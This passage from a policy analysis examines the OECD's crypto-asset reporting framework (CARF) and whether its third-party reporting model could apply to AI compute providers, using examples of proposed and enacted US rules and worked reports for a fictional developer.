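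Any such forecast depends heavily on how people are expected to respond. Suppose that a country's residents make €1 billion of gains on exchanges covered by CARF, declare 11% of them, and owe tax at 25%. If everyone declares in full once reporting starts, the government collects about €222 million more. If they respond as the Danes did, it collects about €66 million more. The forecast depends just as much on crypto prices, because there may be few gains to tax in a year when prices fall.

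### A proper test on 2027 data

The evidence suggests that most users declare nothing, that reporting makes some of them declare, and that some others move their trades. Researchers can start to measure CARF's effect when the first data arrive in September 2027. Comparing the number of declarations before and after CARF won't be enough, because declarations also rise and fall with crypto prices.

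The different start dates allow a better comparison. The UK reports trades from 2026, while Hong Kong reports them only from 2027. If reporting works, French customers of British exchanges should declare more of their 2026 gains than French customers of Hong Kong exchanges, and the difference should shrink for 2027. Researchers would have to group people by the exchange they used in 2025, before collection began, so that customers who switched to Hong Kong exchanges to avoid the reports don't distort the comparison. CARF has no data for 2025, but researchers could use bank transfers instead, as in Denmark.

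Bank transfers would also help to show who left the reporting exchanges. The CARF files will include each customer's transfers to unidentified wallets, but there will be no earlier year for comparison, so a large total for 2026 could be either a reaction to the new rules or customers' usual behaviour.

French residents will file their 2026 tax returns in the spring of 2027, months before the foreign data arrive, so those returns can only show whether people declare because they expect to be reported. To measure the added effect of the data, the tax authority could identify everyone whose CARF report shows sales but whose return shows none, then write to a random half of them immediately and the rest a year later. It would also need to audit a random sample of crypto users in full to estimate how much tax is still unpaid, because the reports don't match sales with the cost of the units sold.

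## Compute providers as a possible new class of reporting intermediary

Some AI researchers want governments to extend third-party reporting to compute providers, which rent out computing power. These companies would check who their largest AI customers are and report some of them to a government. This would go further than any earlier extension, because no tax depends on how much computing power someone uses.

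### Online platforms and payment firms

In 2020 the OECD published model rules for online platforms where people rent out rooms, drive passengers or do odd jobs, and a year later it extended them to sales of goods. A platform such as Airbnb or eBay reports what each seller earned. The EU made these rules law from 2023, exempting anyone who makes fewer than 30 sales of goods a year for no more than €2,000 in total. A foreign platform must register and report if it has sellers in the EU, so the EU went further here than it did with crypto exchanges.

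Payment firms followed in January 2024, when banks and similar businesses in the EU began reporting anyone who receives more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter. The reports go into a central database, where officials look for shops that sell to EU consumers without paying value added tax.

With CARF, as with these two systems, governments noticed that taxable activity had moved to a new kind of business and made that business report the activity to tax authorities.

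### Why researchers chose compute providers

Developers train large AI models for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Many can't afford to own all the chips they need, so they rent them from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to check their customers' identities, as banks do. Models trained with more computing power are generally more capable, and so more likely to help someone design a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. A government could find the developers of such models by asking who rents the most chips. Egan and Heim also wanted to close a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them.

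The checks would start at a threshold number of operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Egan and Heim suggested the number used to train models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider would collect the customer's registration documents, the names of its directors and owners, and a short description of the project. It would report the customer to the US Commerce Department only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because it had strong ties to a country of concern.

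In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers also check what customers say about their work against technical data, and said providers could refuse to serve those who break the rules. To protect privacy, a provider might report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and would have providers log all use and turn away unverified customers above a threshold, as part of a system that could pause AI development worldwide.

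Most of the reports in the first two proposals would resemble the ones banks file about suspicious customers, whereas CARF's reports are routine and don't depend on suspicion. Both papers use banks' customer checks and the FATF as models, and neither seems to mention CARF. The case for using CARF as a model for compute is therefore separate, and may fail even if the papers' own arguments succeed.

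### What happened to the proposals

The US government had already started on something similar. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identity-check rules for cloud companies to combat hacking. In October 2023 President Biden added a duty to report foreign customers who train very large AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two in a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the draft would require cloud companies to verify all their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers keep similar identity records, and report certain transactions involving large AI models.

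Industry groups disliked the draft. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that it didn't define its key terms coherently and so covered far too much. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF doubted that identity checks would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used valid accounts, and warned that the checks would divert staff from real security work. These are good objections to checking every foreign customer of every cloud company, but much weaker ones to checking the few customers who rent thousands of AI chips.

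President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the AI reporting duty. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the rule as a proposal in March 2025. There is no sign that the department has finalised it since.

Congress has moved slowly too. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control the remote use of restricted chips. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, after a similar bill died in the Senate in the previous Congress (Caixin Global, 2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It had still not become law in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A day later, two members of the House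 introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to the news agency IANS (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

The Commerce Department then acted without waiting for Congress. Its Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule avoids this obstacle by controlling the supply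 of chips according to how the data centre will use them.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. The measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers, and those that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

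Of these measures, the November rule comes closest to what Egan and Heim wanted, but it is a licensing rule aimed at particular countries. It doesn't require regular reports on every large customer or provide for exchanging them with other governments.

### Comparing compute with crypto

For CARF's method to work with compute, six things have to be true.

| Premise | What CARF had | What compute has |
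|---|---|---|
| A business in the middle sees the activity | Exchanges see each trade and its value | Providers see chips and hours, but usually not what the customer does with them |
| The rules can define that business by its function | The test of "effectuating" exchanges for customers | Several proposed definitions, but no agreed one |
| Identity checks already exist | Anti-money-laundering checks in many countries | Commercial checks on large customers and the new US ownership checks |
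| Every provider can report the same quantity | Units of crypto and their value in ordinary currency | Chip-hours, which convert roughly into operations |
| Governments have a legal way to exchange the data | A tax convention and the file-transfer system built for the CRS | Nothing comparable |
| Enough countries join | 77 commitments by October 2026 | No commitments, though fewer countries are needed |

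### What a provider can see

An exchange knows that Claire bought bitcoin because it carried out the trade. Similarly, a compute provider knows that a customer used 16,000 chips for 90 days because it bills by the hour, but it usually can't tell directly whether the customer trained a new model, ran an existing one for millions of users or simulated the weather. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data, and some sell services that make looking technically impossible.

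Heim and colleagues think providers could often tell from the outside whether a customer is training a large model. During large-scale training, the chips tend to run at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little internet traffic. In one experiment, a program trained on records from an MIT computing centre could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But they warn that real customers' work varies more, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider has 200 large customers, of whom 10 are training large models. A program that is right 95% of the time about each group would flag nine or ten of the trainers and about as many customers who were not training large models. A developer could also disguise its training, though this would make the training less efficient.

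CARF suggests a simpler answer: leave the purpose out. An exchange doesn't report why Claire bought bitcoin, and the tax authority can ask her if it needs to know. A compute provider could likewise report only each customer's chips and hours. The regulator would learn whom to question, which is less than a tax authority learns from CARF but still useful.

### Defining the provider and identifying the customer

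A CARF-style definition might cover anyone who, as a business, lets customers run software of their choice on AI chips. It would exclude a company that sells access to its own chatbot, as Heim and colleagues' definition does.

The main difficulty is that several companies may stand between the chips and the developer. One might own the building, another might own the chips, and a third might rent the chips in bulk and resell them by the hour. The reseller knows the customer, while the owner of the chips has the more reliable record of how much they ran. Under CARF's approach, both would report and the tax authority would accept the duplicates. Duplicates would do more damage in compute reporting, because a regulator who added them up might conclude that a developer had used twice as much compute as it had. To avoid this, the reports would have to show which provider rented its chips from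 which.

Identity checks should be manageable for large customers even though, as Egan and Heim pointed out, US cloud providers had no legal duty in 2023 to verify a customer before giving it access to advanced AI chips. A customer who wants thousands of chips normally has to negotiate a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, and the provider wants to be sure of getting paid. The customer will also have its company documents ready, because its bank asks for them. Hidden ownership is harder to deal with. A company in Singapore with two employees may be renting on behalf of someone else, and a provider that is paid on time has little reason to ask. The November rule gives data centres a reason to ask, but only about owners from certain countries.

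### A unit that every provider can report

To convert chip-hours into operations, a provider multiplies the hours by the chip's maximum speed and then by the share of that maximum the customer used. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour, but chips usually run below their maximum because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

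Even experts can get different answers. Heim and colleagues write that a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Biden order, takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days if the customer uses 34% of the chips' capacity. With the speed given above, the same assumptions give about 38,000. They may have used a different chip speed. An H100 can also do roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and the provider may not know whether the customer used them.

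Of the six premises, this one is the easiest to satisfy for compute. A regulator could rank the permitted methods and require providers to state which one they used, as the OECD did for valuing crypto transfers. Or it could ask only for the chip type and hours and do the conversion itself.

### Treaties and member countries

Governments can't send compute reports through the tax convention that CARF relies on, because the convention restricts the data to tax purposes. They would have to negotiate a new agreement and find authorities that can keep the data safe. Heim and colleagues expect privacy disputes even between allies, since the EU's top court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The reports would mostly concern companies, which have weaker privacy rights than individuals, but they would still contain information valuable to competitors,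 such as when a developer rented 16,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could satisfy American rules by reporting to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would share some information with the United States. This is close to automatic exchange, except that the provider would deal directly with foreign governments, which CARF avoids.

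Gaps in membership would matter less for compute than for crypto. A crypto exchange can move to another country within months, but a data centre is harder to move because it needs a building, cooling and an enormous power supply. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have enough power for a large training run, and American companies own most of them. A country could require a report simply because the chips are on its territory, so an offshore company like Petrel, the exchange from the earlier example, couldn't avoid reporting by keeping its managers elsewhere.

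The United States also has more leverage than the Global Forum, because American companies design most of the best chips. Heim and colleagues describe a "club" whose members get the chips in return for supervising their data centres. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion already face the threat of import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports. This leverage shrinks as other countries get better chips of their own, and American policy isn't very stable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), for example, relaxed the bureau's approach to some chip exports to China. Some countries may also try to attract data centres by promising not to ask about the centres' customers, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes.

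### A model report for one customer

Suppose Heron, an AI developer in France, rents H100s from a provider in the UK. It uses 16,000 of them from January to March and another 2,000 all year. A report modelled on CARF would begin with Heron's name, address, taxpayer number and controlling persons, followed by yearly totals.

| Reported total | Large cluster | Small cluster | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
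| Chips | 16,000 H100s | 2,000 H100s | At most 18,000 at once |
| Days rented | 90 | 365 | Not added |
| Chip-hours | 34.6 million | 17.5 million | 52.1 million |
| Maximum operations | 1.24 × 10^26 | 0.63 × 10^26 | 1.87 × 10^26 |
| Estimated operations, at 40% of capacity | 0.50 × 10^26 | 0.25 × 10^26 | 0.75 × 10^26 |

Heron's maximum for the year is above 10^26 operations, but its estimated total is below, so whether it has crossed a threshold of 10^26 depends on which row the law refers to.

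The report would be most useful to a regulator that can compare it with other information. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. Heron's large cluster performed about five times that many operations. If Heron has not notified the Commission, an official has good grounds to write to it, just as a tax inspector would write to Marta about her undeclared swap.

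But Heron might have an innocent explanation. It may have used the large cluster to train ten small models with 0.5 × 10^25 operations each, none of which would need a notification. If it trained one large model instead, the final run probably took only part of the total, because developers experiment first. Egan and Heim note that developers may use two to four times as much computing power as the final run needs. That would put Heron's final run between about 1.2 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations, still above the EU's threshold.

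The report also does not show what the model can do. Better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models relevant to biological and chemical weapons need little computing power. A customer who trained one of those models would therefore attract less attention in this report than a company that makes animated films.

### A developer that owns its chips

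If Heron builds its own data centre, it would have to report on itself, which would remove the main benefit of third-party reporting. A government can't rely on AI developers being more honest than the taxpayers in the Danish audit experiment, who hid far more of the income that only they reported than of the income that third parties also reported.

This affects the companies governments care about most. Google and Meta run their own data centres. Other leading developers have close ties to their providers, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. Heim and colleagues worry that providers and developers would have an unusually strong incentive to collude, since both profit from rapid progress. They suggest inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for the data centres.

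Just as an exchange reports Marta's withdrawal to her self-held wallet under CARF, a chip seller could report that it delivered 20,000 H100s to Heron. Those chips can perform at most 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, which gives the regulator an upper limit on how much computation Heron could have used for training on them in that time. Heim and colleagues mention a register of chip sales as a way to check on providers, and it would probably be more useful here than any report from Heron. Google designs its own chips, so the manufacturer would have to report their delivery.

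### A customer that uses several providers

If Heron splits a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three providers, each sees only 0.4 × 10^26, so none of them would notice that Heron had passed a threshold of 10^26. Bank customers do the same when they divide a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a report.

Egan and Heim want providers to share information about such customers, but American competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other. Heim and colleagues add that a new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold is just above what current models use, a developer would have to split a next-generation run among more than ten providers to hide it. However, a developer whose run is only 20% over the threshold needs just two.

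CARF's method works better here than either proposal. Each provider would report to its own government, and the home regulator would add up the reports using Heron's taxpayer number, so no provider would have to tell a competitor anything. The method works only if providers start reporting well below the level that worries the regulator, say at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, which means more reports about harmless customers. The regulator would also need to know each customer's controlling owners, in case Heron rents through three subsidiaries. A run from November to February would appear in two yearly reports, so the reports would need monthly figures as well.

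### Peer-to-peer markets in computing power

Some websites let people rent out spare computer chips to strangers. If a company runs the site and takes the payments, it could report much as a platform like Airbnb does. On Akash Network, by contrast, buyers and sellers find each other through a blockchain. As with decentralised exchanges, regulators would have to ask whether anyone has control or sufficient influence over the market.

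For now, these markets matter less to AI regulators than decentralised exchanges do to tax authorities, because large-scale training works best on chips that sit together with very fast connections, and chips in different cities exchange data slowly. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model on chips spread over three continents, using roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the Biden order's threshold. Distributed training methods have improved since, and if a reporting rule made ordinary providers less attractive to some developers, more money would go into improving these methods further.

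### Six years is a long time in AI

The G20 asked for CARF in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the first exchanges of data are due by September 2027, nearly six and a half years later. In 2023 Egan and Heim estimated that training compute was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow between 64-fold and 4,096-fold in six years. If negotiators had set a compute threshold at the start to cover a handful of developers, it might cover hundreds by the first exchange.

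The yearly cycle is also too slow. If Heron finishes its training run in March 2026, a report that follows CARF's timetable could reach France as late as September 2027. By then Heron will probably have released its model and may already have replaced it. The same delay is tolerable for tax, because Claire will still owe the money.

Compute reporting doesn't have to be this slow. Providers usually know about large orders in advance, so they could report when they sign the contract. Payment firms in the EU report every quarter. A country acting alone can also move faster, as the United States did when it put its November rule into force on the day it was published. Negotiations between countries are harder to shorten, and compute reporting would start without the treaty, computer systems and experience that CARF took over from the CRS.

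### Who would receive the reports

Under CARF the data go to the customer's home country, which is usually owed the tax and so has a reason to use them.

With compute, the customer's home country may be the wrong recipient. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia. A CARF-style system would send the report to China, which may well know about the project already and may be paying for it. The United States wants the information most, and would rather prevent the rental altogether. Even a friendly government might hesitate to investigate its most promising AI company, particularly if most of the harm from an accident would fall on other countries.

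Governments could instead put the reports in a shared database, as the EU does with payments. Each government could then see what developers in the other countries were doing. But each would also have to reveal how much computing power its own developers use, and Heim and colleagues think states would have strong incentives to misuse such access.

A regulator also needs a rule to enforce. The report about Heron is valuable because EU law requires Heron to notify the Commission. In a country with no such duty, officials who learned that a company had rented a lot of chips could do little about it, although the figures might help them decide whether they need a law. The benefits would also be hard to measure, because nobody can count the accidents that a compute report prevented in the way a tax authority can count the extra tax it collects.

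A CARF-style exchange therefore makes most sense among countries that place similar duties on AI developers and trust each other with the information exchanged. The EU's member states come closest to meeting both conditions. But the Commission already supervises the largest models for all of them, so providers in the EU could report to it directly, and the member states would have nothing to exchange.
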